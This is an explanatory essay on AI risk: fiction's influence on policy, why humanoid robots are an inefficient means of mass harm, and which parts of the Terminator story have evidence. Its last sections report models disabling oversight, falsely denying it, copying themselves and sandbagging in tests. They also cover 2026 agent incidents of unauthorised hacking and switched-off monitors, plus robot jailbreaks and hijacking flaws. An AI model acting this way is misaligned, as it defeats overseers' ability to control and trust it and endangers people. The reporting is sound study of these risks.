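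An experiment with American state legislators shows that stories about AI can get politicians' attention. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes how researchers emailed some legislators a story about AI's effects on society, others expert information, and others only basic details about the organisation involved. The stories attracted as much engagement as the expert information. However, the stories were not science fiction, and the researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links, or signed up for or attended an online seminar, which doesn't show that the stories were equally persuasive.

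### *WarGames* and the president

The best-documented case of a film influencing computer policy is *WarGames* (1983). In it, a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer, which can't tell the game from reality, nearly launches the American missiles.

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. According to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

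Kaplan's account of *WarGames* is much stronger evidence of a film's influence than a campaigner's passing reference to *The Terminator*, because Kaplan can trace the steps from the film to a question, an investigation and a policy. Members of Congress also discussed the film while considering laws against computer crime. It seems to have sped up action on a danger that many officials had neglected.

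The computer scientist Willis Ware had already warned in the 1960s that outsiders could break into networked computers, and the film's writers consulted him while working on the script. Vessey's staff could then check the idea against real systems. If they had found that no outsider could get in, the president's question might have led to nothing more. Government specialists already knew about the weakness, so Reagan might eventually have signed a similar directive without the film.

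Supporters of public campaigns often cite another 1983 film, *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) includes it among films that raised the profile of an issue and mobilised the public. However, Americans were already arguing fiercely about nuclear weapons that year, so it is hard to separate the film's effect from that of the wider debate. There is at least a record, for *WarGames*, of what the president asked and what his officials did next.

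The computer in *WarGames* has no human body and no wish to harm anyone. It nearly kills millions of people because it pursues the task it was built for without understanding that the game has real consequences. The policy that followed the film was mostly about keeping intruders out of computers, although the film could also have prompted officials to ask whether such a machine should control missiles at all.

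## The case that human-shaped robots are an inefficient way to do harm

The computers in *WarGames* and *The Terminator* are dangerous because people have connected them to nuclear missiles. A machine that can launch missiles has little need of a robot with two arms and two legs. Many people who work on AI safety think the same is true outside films, and that no capable attacker, human or machine, would rely on such robots to kill on a large scale. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

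1. A capable attacker, whether an army or an AI, chooses its means by cost, speed, scale and how easily someone could stop them.
2. Human-shaped robots do badly on these measures.
3. Other means do better.
4. Human-shaped robots are therefore unlikely to be the main route to mass harm.

This conclusion is modest, since a humanoid robot could still kill somebody and an army might find uses for a few thousand of them. The argument also covers only attackers who plan. It doesn't cover accidents, such as a factory robot crushing a worker, or an AI that is confused about its task and might use whatever machines it controls. It also doesn't cover people who care more about frightening others than about killing them. An armed machine that walks has most of the qualities Slovic grouped under "dread", so a terrorist or a dictator might think it worth the money.

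### Early versions

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early version of the argument in his short book *Smarter Than Us* (2014). People steer the future because they are the cleverest animals, not the strongest or fastest, so machines that became cleverer than people would steer it instead. A description of the book on the website of IEET, a think tank concerned with new technology, includes the phrase "Forget lumbering Terminators". TechCentral's *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014) similarly contrasts the real risks with the Terminator's strength and armour.

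The best-known version of this argument is probably the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, complains about news stories illustrated with an evil-looking armed robot. It worries instead about a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with ours, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Such an AI might outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders or design new weapons. Even if nobody could build robots, it could pay or trick people into acting for it.

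Armstrong's point is about where power comes from, and the institute's is that an AI could do without a body. Neither shows that robots would be a poor choice, since something can be unnecessary and still useful. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, makes the charge of inefficiency more directly in its guide to fictional AI. The guide calls human-shaped killer robots unlikely and objects in a footnote to building one because "It's so inefficient!" The footnote supports this only with a joke about superintelligences and "inferior meat-bags".

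The Terminator has a better reason for its human shape than most critics acknowledge, because it has to get past sentries disguised as a person, which a tank can't do. But the disguise only works if the robot looks human at close range, and the common models of 2026 do not. Unitree's G1, one of the best known, is about 1.3 metres tall and has a blank visor for a face.

### Price, batteries and falls

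Humanoids have become much cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese company, launched the G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model, the R1, at $5,900 the following year. Full-sized machines have generally cost far more. For an army, $16,000 is a small sum if the robot can do a soldier's job, so price alone is a weak argument against humanoids, though it is stronger when other weapons can do the same damage for less.

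Batteries are a harder problem to solve. The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, and Apollo, a larger robot from the American company Apptronik, runs for about four. If charging took as long as running, half of any force would be charging at any moment. Swapping batteries helps, but a person or another machine has to bring the charged ones. Defenders could also cut off the electricity and wait for the robots to run down.

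Speed is no longer an obvious weakness of humanoid robots. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, averaging about 42 kilometres an hour and beating Usain Bolt's world record by nearly a second. But a running track is predictable and the robot knows where to go, as the roboticist Wai-keung Fung points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*. Martial-arts displays can also mislead. Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that Unitree's engineers got the robots' kung fu moves by recording human experts. It is impressive that the robots kept their balance while reproducing those moves, but they did not have to work out how to fight anyone.

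A robot on two legs can also fall over. Fung notes that a robot arm bolted to the floor can reach forward without that risk, whereas a humanoid may have to shift its hips, legs and feet just to reach across a table. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes failures outside the laboratory. Fauna Robotics had taught its robot to walk on almost every surface when a rough, high-friction carpet tripped it, and its engineers responded by buying many carpets. Some older Agility Robotics robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. Engineers can fix faults like these, but a robot army would need many engineers, or robots that could repair one another.

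### What the robots can do with their hands

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write and run code to control a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks. It could keep its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

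The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Every model could walk the robot across a warehouse without moving a package, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of the laundry task.

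In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong says grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The robot moved for only a small part of each session. A separate controller kept it upright throughout, so the test shows less about walking than the perfect scores suggest.

Anthropic reported in July that the most advanced language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They did much better when supervising a controller that engineers had trained to move the body. Specialised robot models, which turn camera images into movements, are often better at controlling the body. In the same month, Google DeepMind (2026) announced its first model to control an entire humanoid. The model could walk the robot Apollo to a table, pick up a watering can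 and put it in a bin.

DeepMind's next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, has worked in real factories. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, one in Hungary and one in Germany, Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from boxes of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%. That is good for picking parts and poor for any plan with many steps. If a plan needed 20 steps in a row, each with a 96% chance of success and no opportunity to try again, the whole plan would work only about 44% of the time:

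0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

A robot that notices its mistakes can do better, and Apollo 2 corrected some gaps in the trays by itself. But in a factory, the lighting, the boxes and the task stay much the same from hour to hour, and nobody is trying to stop the robot.

The newest controllers are also vulnerable to a lost connection. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was too large to run on board a robot and paused for seconds at a time between movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A humanoid that depends on such a model would lose the model's abilities as soon as someone cut the connection, though a smaller model on board might keep it walking.

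### One robot for every 8,000 people

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. One Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the head of another Chinese industry body put that figure at over 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Galbot's G1, for example, has two arms but moves on four wheels, and some people would not call it a humanoid.

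Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* reports that Counterpoint counted a little over 38,000 humanoid robots for the first nine months of the year. Counterpoint had earlier counted about 16,000 new installations in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. Together these come to about 54,000 robots, or one for every 150,000 people on Earth. Doubling the total to allow for undercounting gives one for about every 75,000 people.

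Few humanoid robots do anything resembling a soldier's work. In the first half of 2026, a third of shipments went to entertainment and performances, 27% to research and collecting training data, and 19% to customer service and guiding visitors. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to warehouses and logistics.

But the number is growing quickly. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year and none of the robots broke, there would be about 1.1 million humanoids by the end of 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is sceptical of such forecasts in general. He argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume the supply chains and customer support will appear on their own.

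Even a million robots would amount to only one for every 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. England and Wales have roughly one police officer for every 400 people, which is twenty times as many per person, and the police can usually count on the public's cooperation. If each robot killed one person every day, without breaking down, recharging or losing a fight, they would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years, to kill everyone, which would give humanity plenty of time to respond.

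An average is misleading if the robots are all in one place. A million of them in a city of ten million would be one for every ten residents, and could do terrible harm. The arithmetic is evidence against humanoids as a way to exterminate humanity, but it doesn't rule out a massacre.

### Small drones

The war in Ukraine is a much better guide to how machines kill people in large numbers. Both sides use small drones that carry explosives and fly into their targets, usually guided by a pilot watching through the drone's camera. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides. This is an estimate by an official of a country at war, and it covers several kinds of drone, but nobody seriously disputes that drones have become one of the main weapons.

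The figures below compare a typical drone of this type with a humanoid. They are approximate, and the drone figures mostly date from 2025.

| | Humanoid robot | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,000 for a basic Unitree G1 at launch | About $500 |
| Speed | 42 km/h in a record sprint | Often over 100 km/h |
| Running time | Two to four hours | Usually under half an hour |
| Numbers | 50,000 to 60,000 shipments expected worldwide in 2026 | About 4.5 million that Ukraine alone planned to buy in 2025 |

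A G1 costs as much as 32 such drones. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of the ones Ukraine used did not reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. At those rates, between 6 and 13 of the 32 would reach their targets. A humanoid can in principle fight more than once, but it would have to survive and succeed about 6 to 13 times to match drones of the same total price.

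For killing people, a $500 drone that flies over walls and ditches has clear advantages over a humanoid that may trip on small obstacles. But drones can't search a cellar for long, guard prisoners or hold a town, so both armies still need infantry, and a humanoid that could replace a soldier would be useful. Casualty figures also reflect which weapons the armies had available, including periods when Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

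The comparison with drones supports the case against the human shape, but it undermines a broader claim sometimes made alongside it, that physical machines are a distraction from the real danger. Drones with some autonomy are robots by the usual definition, and drones already kill on a large scale. In most cases a human pilot decided to attack, so these are not examples of machines turning on people.

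The main advantage of an AI acting through software would be that it could run in thousands of places at once if there are enough computers, whereas a factory has to build every extra robot. It also wouldn't have to travel to its target. This makes the non-robotic routes on the Future of Life Institute's list look cheap and fast, though the page has no measurements comparable to the drone figures. How much harm software could do, and how easily people could stop it, depend heavily on what people have connected to it.

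### A world built for people

People who build humanoids have a good reply to the charge of inefficiency, which is that stairs, door handles, ladders, tools and car seats all suit the human body. As DeepMind put it when announcing its humanoid controller, "The world is built for human movements". A specialised machine may be better at any single job, but a humanoid could do many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. An attacker might value that too, since a robot that can use ordinary doors and vehicles can go almost anywhere people can.

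A human shape also helps with training. Engineers can record a person's movements and adapt them for a robot with similar limbs, as Unitree did with kung fu. They can also have somebody operate the robot remotely and train it on the recordings. A machine with six legs or four arms could not copy people so directly.

But a robot rarely needs the whole human shape to work among people. Galbot's wheeled robot works in shops, and wheels are enough wherever there are ramps and lifts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for robots that could drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs. Several human-shaped entrants fell over in the 2015 final. The winner, a South Korean humanoid called DRC-Hubo, could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs.

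Destroying things is also generally easier than working with them. A robot that unloads a dishwasher has to handle every plate without breaking it, and in a side experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. Using a weapon takes less care. An attacker may also have only one job in mind, so the versatility that justifies a human shape in a kitchen is worth less to them.

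### Robots that are already there

If companies and households buy millions of humanoids for ordinary work, an AI or a criminal who hijacked them would not have to pay for them, so the price comparison with drones would be irrelevant. The robots would also already be charged and indoors. An attacker might therefore choose them over a better weapon that it would have to make and deliver.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including the G1. An attacker within range could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

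The market is also concentrated, so a flaw in one company's software could affect a large share of the world's humanoids. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese makers AGIBOT and Unitree accounted for 28.8% and 26.1% of shipments, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports that Unitree had already shipped more than 7,000 in the first half of the year, which brings its nine-month total to about 11,000. If someone took control of all of them at once, there would be one for about every 700,000 people in the world. Most would be far from a crowd, and their batteries would run out within hours.

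The danger to people near the robots could be more serious. Counterpoint expects AGIBOT to have about a thousand robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026, among visitors who have no reason to keep away from them. Even a clumsy robot can hurt a child by falling on them. A company that buys this many robots should ask who can send them instructions, and whether staff can stop them all without using the network.

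An attacker may also be able to make a robot misbehave with a jailbreak, an instruction worded to get an AI system to do something it should refuse. In a robot, the result is a physical act. DeepMind has published about 1,500 such instructions for testing. Infobae reports that DeepMind's newest safety monitor resisted 99.5% of them, while UA.News puts the figure at 98.8%. Both are much higher than the previous version's score. At those rates, about 8 to 18 of 1,500 attempts would succeed. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and one who controls the robot's software can remove the monitor.

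Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that advanced AI with a body carries distinct risks that current technology and regulation do not adequately address. They are enthusiastic about the benefits, such as more independence for old and disabled people, which are also a reason to expect large fleets. Their concern would hold even if humanoids were poor weapons, because many robots with the same weaknesses would be close to people.

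### Work after a takeover

An AI that got rid of people would still need workers to keep its computers running. Those computers would depend on power stations, cooling systems and spare parts, and the factories that make advanced chips depend on mines, chemical plants and shipping. People now do much of this work by hand, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably lose its electricity soon afterwards.

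Čapek raised this difficulty in *R.U.R.* After their victory, the robots discover that they don't know how to make more robots, because the only instructions have been burned. They beg the last man alive to work out the method again.

Robots would therefore matter more as workers than as killers to an AI that planned further ahead. As a hypothetical example, if keeping its computers running took the physical labour of 10 million people, and each robot could replace one worker, the AI would need 10 million robots.

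At half a million robots a year, factories would take 20 years to build 10 million. If output instead started at 60,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, the total would pass 10 million during 2033. The timeline depends almost entirely on how long the growth lasts. Robots that could build robots might sustain it, but today's machines are far from running the whole supply chain. According to the research group Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or a remote operator.

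These workers would not all have to be humanoids. A mine needs diggers and lorries, and a new factory can be laid out for machines on wheels or rails. The human shape would be most useful at the beginning, while the AI still depended on plants built for human workers. The AI might also keep some people working for it through payment, deception or threats, as the Future of Life Institute suggests, and put off building robots for years.

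An AI that depended on human labour would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, which makes a sudden robot massacre less likely. This dependence also weakens the claim that an internet connection is all such a system would need. A connection might be enough to cause a disaster, but the AI would need a great deal of machinery to survive the disaster without human help.

### Humanoids in the army

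Some military planners may disagree that humanoids make poor weapons. The American startup Foundation has promoted its Phantom humanoid for military use as well as factory work, and *TIME* reported in March 2026 that the company had sent two to Ukraine. The appeal is that a humanoid could in theory carry a soldier's equipment, enter a building first and use the weapons an army already owns, and no soldier dies if the robot is destroyed.

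Two robots are only a trial, and armies test many machines that they never buy in quantity. A startup that wants contracts also has a strong incentive to publicise its tests. Even large orders would mainly show that humanoids were useful for some of a soldier's tasks, such as scouting or carrying supplies, not that they were the cheapest way to kill many people.

Large military orders for humanoids would, however, make hijacking more dangerous. The robots would come with weapons, spare batteries, repair crews and software meant to help them find people. These would remove several of the weaknesses that limit the harm a hijacked theme-park guide robot could do.

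### How fast the robots are improving

Arguments that rely on the clumsiness of today's robots may soon be out of date. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks. By November, the best language model was succeeding at 61% of the tasks in the simulated G1, a body it had not been built to control. The difference between these figures doesn't measure progress, because they come from different tests and simulated plates are easier to handle than real ones. But other evidence suggests that progress is quick.

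In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the inventor of a set of challenges for humanoids describes trying to choose tasks beyond the methods of the time. He expected tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Within months, robots had done them using only cameras, after learning from hundreds of demonstrations. He admits that he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

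Some gains in robot performance don't require a better AI model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With its original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new control software that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took a median of 4 minutes. The average cost of the AI's processing fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

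The inefficiency argument does not depend on humanoids remaining too incompetent to be dangerous, which would be a poor bet. It compares them with other means of doing harm. Better AI also improves drones, wheeled robots and software, several of which had a head start. Humanoids would overtake them only if progress favoured legs and hands. That could happen for work in houses, where versatility matters most, but there is little reason to expect it for killing. Better software also will not increase the energy a battery holds, though it may help engineers design a better battery.

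### Shape, machinery and physical power

An attacker who has to buy its machines would do more harm for its money with small drones than with humanoid robots, and the advantage is so large that even big errors in the figures would not reverse it. The case against humanoids is much weaker for an attacker who can seize robots that other people have bought. There are currently too few humanoids for hijacked ones to threaten more than the people near them, but a forecast of roughly a million by 2030 makes the security of their software worth taking seriously now.

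The argument that human-shaped robots are an inefficient way to do harm does not extend to robots in general. Cheap drones have already killed people in very large numbers, and robots are not inherently slow, expensive or easy to stop.

An AI that begins as software could do serious damage through computers and through people who act for it, but it would still need people until machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Humanoid sales are a poor measure of how close that is. It would be more useful to track how much of this work machines of any kind can do without human help, and whether people can still switch those machines off.

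## Which AI dangers have technical evidence behind them

An AI that meant harm would have little reason to build humanoid soldiers, but it might do harm in other ways. People tend to accept or reject the *Terminator* story as a whole, although some parts have good evidence behind them and others have almost none. It makes more sense to check the evidence for each part separately, as with any other supposed danger of AI.

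A grounded risk is a danger with a specified mechanism and evidence that its steps can occur. Five questions help to show how well grounded a danger is:

1. Is the mechanism specified? Someone should be able to explain how the AI system leads to the harm.
2. Has anyone observed each step, at least in a laboratory?
3. Is there a record of incidents?
4. What do informed forecasters say, and how far do they disagree?
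5. Which defences stand in the way?

Asteroids are a useful comparison because the risk they pose is well supported by evidence but improbable. No asteroid is known to have destroyed a city, but astronomers can calculate what a large one would do. They watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 2013 a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. Forecasters agree that a catastrophic impact is very unlikely in any one century, and NASA has shown that it can change a small asteroid's orbit.

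This section sorts AI dangers into three grades according to the evidence for them. A danger is well grounded if its mechanism is clear and its main steps have happened outside the laboratory. It is partly grounded if an important step has happened only in tests or has not happened yet. It is weakly grounded if nobody can explain how it would happen or if the evidence is against it.

### The *Terminator* story in parts

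| Part of the story | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A computer suddenly becomes self-aware | Weakly grounded | Nobody can explain why consciousness would appear at a particular moment, and a dangerous AI might not need it |
| It hates people | Weakly grounded | There is no good evidence of lasting hostility in AI systems |
| It protects itself in order to reach a goal | Partly grounded | The mechanism is clear and AI models have behaved this way in tests, but there is no clear case in ordinary use |
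| It commands weapons | Partly grounded | Some weapons already select their own targets, but no AI is publicly known to control nuclear missiles alone |
| Rivalry makes its builders less careful | Partly grounded | The pressure is real, but companies have sometimes delayed models for safety |
| People fight it on roughly equal terms | Weakly grounded | One side would probably be far stronger than the other |
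| Its soldiers have a human shape | Weakly grounded | Drones and other machines do the same damage for less |

Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, doesn't hate anyone, though critics of the films often complain about its hatred. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug checked the dialogue. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second, it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it regards as a danger to the mission. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

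Real AI systems sometimes produce hostile text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. Its developers had not intended this. But chatbots learn from human writing, which contains many threats, so a threatening sentence is poor evidence that a chatbot bears ill will.

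In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning. Researchers study a more modest property called situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test. If a model behaves differently when tested, tests can miss a dangerous ability or habit, whether or not the model is conscious. Situational awareness has improved over successive models rather than appearing overnight. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase borrowed from Hemingway's description of going bankrupt. Others, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have taken seriously the possibility of a much faster jump in ability.

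Skynet's self-protection is the most plausible idea in the Terminator films. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which means a system seeks it because it helps with another goal, such as finishing a task. A system can have this goal without fearing death. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one test, a model was led to treat some code as its own, and it copied that code to another server. In other tests, models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

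However, the researchers had built the conflict into these tests, and the phrase "at all costs" encourages misbehaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave such staged demonstrations little weight in its risk assessment. The demonstrations show that models can carry out some of the steps, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

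Skynet could launch missiles only because people gave it control of them, and governments can refuse to do the same. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a sensible defence against that danger, but it is a statement of intent, and neither country can verify that the other is following it.

Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, is a product of Cold War rivalry, and companies that develop AI face a similar problem today. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies do sometimes slow down anyway. OpenAI paused the training of one model for two weeks because unreleased models were misbehaving, and a larger training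 run was still on hold when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was "a good time to slow down" (quoted on the blog thezvi). OpenAI later cancelled the launch of another model that had reportedly been more deceptive in tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Skipped precautions are harder to count because companies seldom announce them.

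A long, even war between people and machines is unlikely, though it suits an audience. A rebellion by today's systems would probably fail quickly, and one by far more capable systems would probably succeed quickly. The two sides would stay evenly matched for years only if the machines stopped improving when they were about as capable as people. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

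The weakly grounded parts of *The Terminator* are mostly the dramatic ones, such as the robot soldiers. The rest of the story is about an AI with a task, a reason to resist interference, and powers that people gave it in a hurry. This is close to what many researchers mean by loss of control, and that general worry is not weakly grounded.

### How people could lose control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults its users until the company withdraws it would not count. They say a loss of control requires an AI system that is capable of undermining human control and tends to use that capability, and that people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

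Developers try to build helpful AI systems, but they train modern systems by rewarding good results, and a system may learn something slightly different from what they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location, which had earned the same reward during training as collecting the coin.

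The reward itself can also be wrong. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model became better at convincing the raters that it was right, but its answers did not become more accurate. An AI with a learned aim that conflicts with what people want is called misaligned. A misaligned video-game program is harmless, but a much more capable system trained to complete tasks might learn to treat rules and supervisors as obstacles.

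### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, there was little evidence from outside staged experiments. It grew quickly in 2026, mostly because of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents as something close to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it decided that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

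Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. Investigators replayed parts of the record from the worst case with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

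The other models behaved differently. One stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although reruns suggest that this was partly luck. Another identified its target as a real company but, almost without question, treated the attack as permitted. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it did not have permission.

According to Anthropic, the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and investigators found no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. The exercises asked for hacking and ran without the usual safeguards, so the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A search that began with about 481 million records found no other case as serious. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models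 did better but still took one in about 30%. Anthropic doesn't know how well the simulated results apply to the real world.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring. One agent, told not to send messages during a task, applied the instruction to automatic security alerts and switched them off. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said both agents had considered keeping the safeguards but had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company did not count these incidents among its most severe, and no outside system was hacked.

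The cause is uncertain. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) suggests that the agents may have been overzealous in following instructions or may tend to evade monitoring. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but also says it has no satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain as overzealousness, though models can also misreport their own work by mistake.

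METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before OpenAI's October disclosures, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 25 also involved some deception. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and took many others from Anthropic's published reports, so the list can't show how common such behaviour is or which company's models are worst.

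METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their limits to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

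Loss of control therefore has some technical evidence behind it. Researchers have described how it could happen, and several of the steps have occurred in real work as well as in tests. But there is no evidence yet of a system combining these steps for long enough to defeat people who are trying to stop it. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to do this. Their evidence ended before December 2025, and part of that judgement already looks out of date. By June, METR was reporting that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategy and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a rebellion would need.

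The existing defences work in some cases and fail in others. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Companies can also isolate their test systems properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents.

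### Why some experts find the worry speculative

Sceptics can make a good case from the same incidents. Engineers mistakenly connected a test to the internet and told the models to attack something, which they did. Other agents misread an instruction. People found and corrected the faults, as they do with other software. On this view, such mistakes show few of the steps that would lead to machines permanently escaping human control. According to Bengio and colleagues, some sceptics doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

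The sceptics are right that every known incident was small enough for people to deal with. But faults that depend on human error will recur, because people will keep making errors, and the agents will be more capable next time. The dispute is largely over whether monitoring and training will improve as quickly as the agents, and nobody can measure that well yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better ways of assessing loss-of-control risk among its research aims.

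Experts also start from different ideas of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. Overall, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 35% agreed that people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. Even so, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

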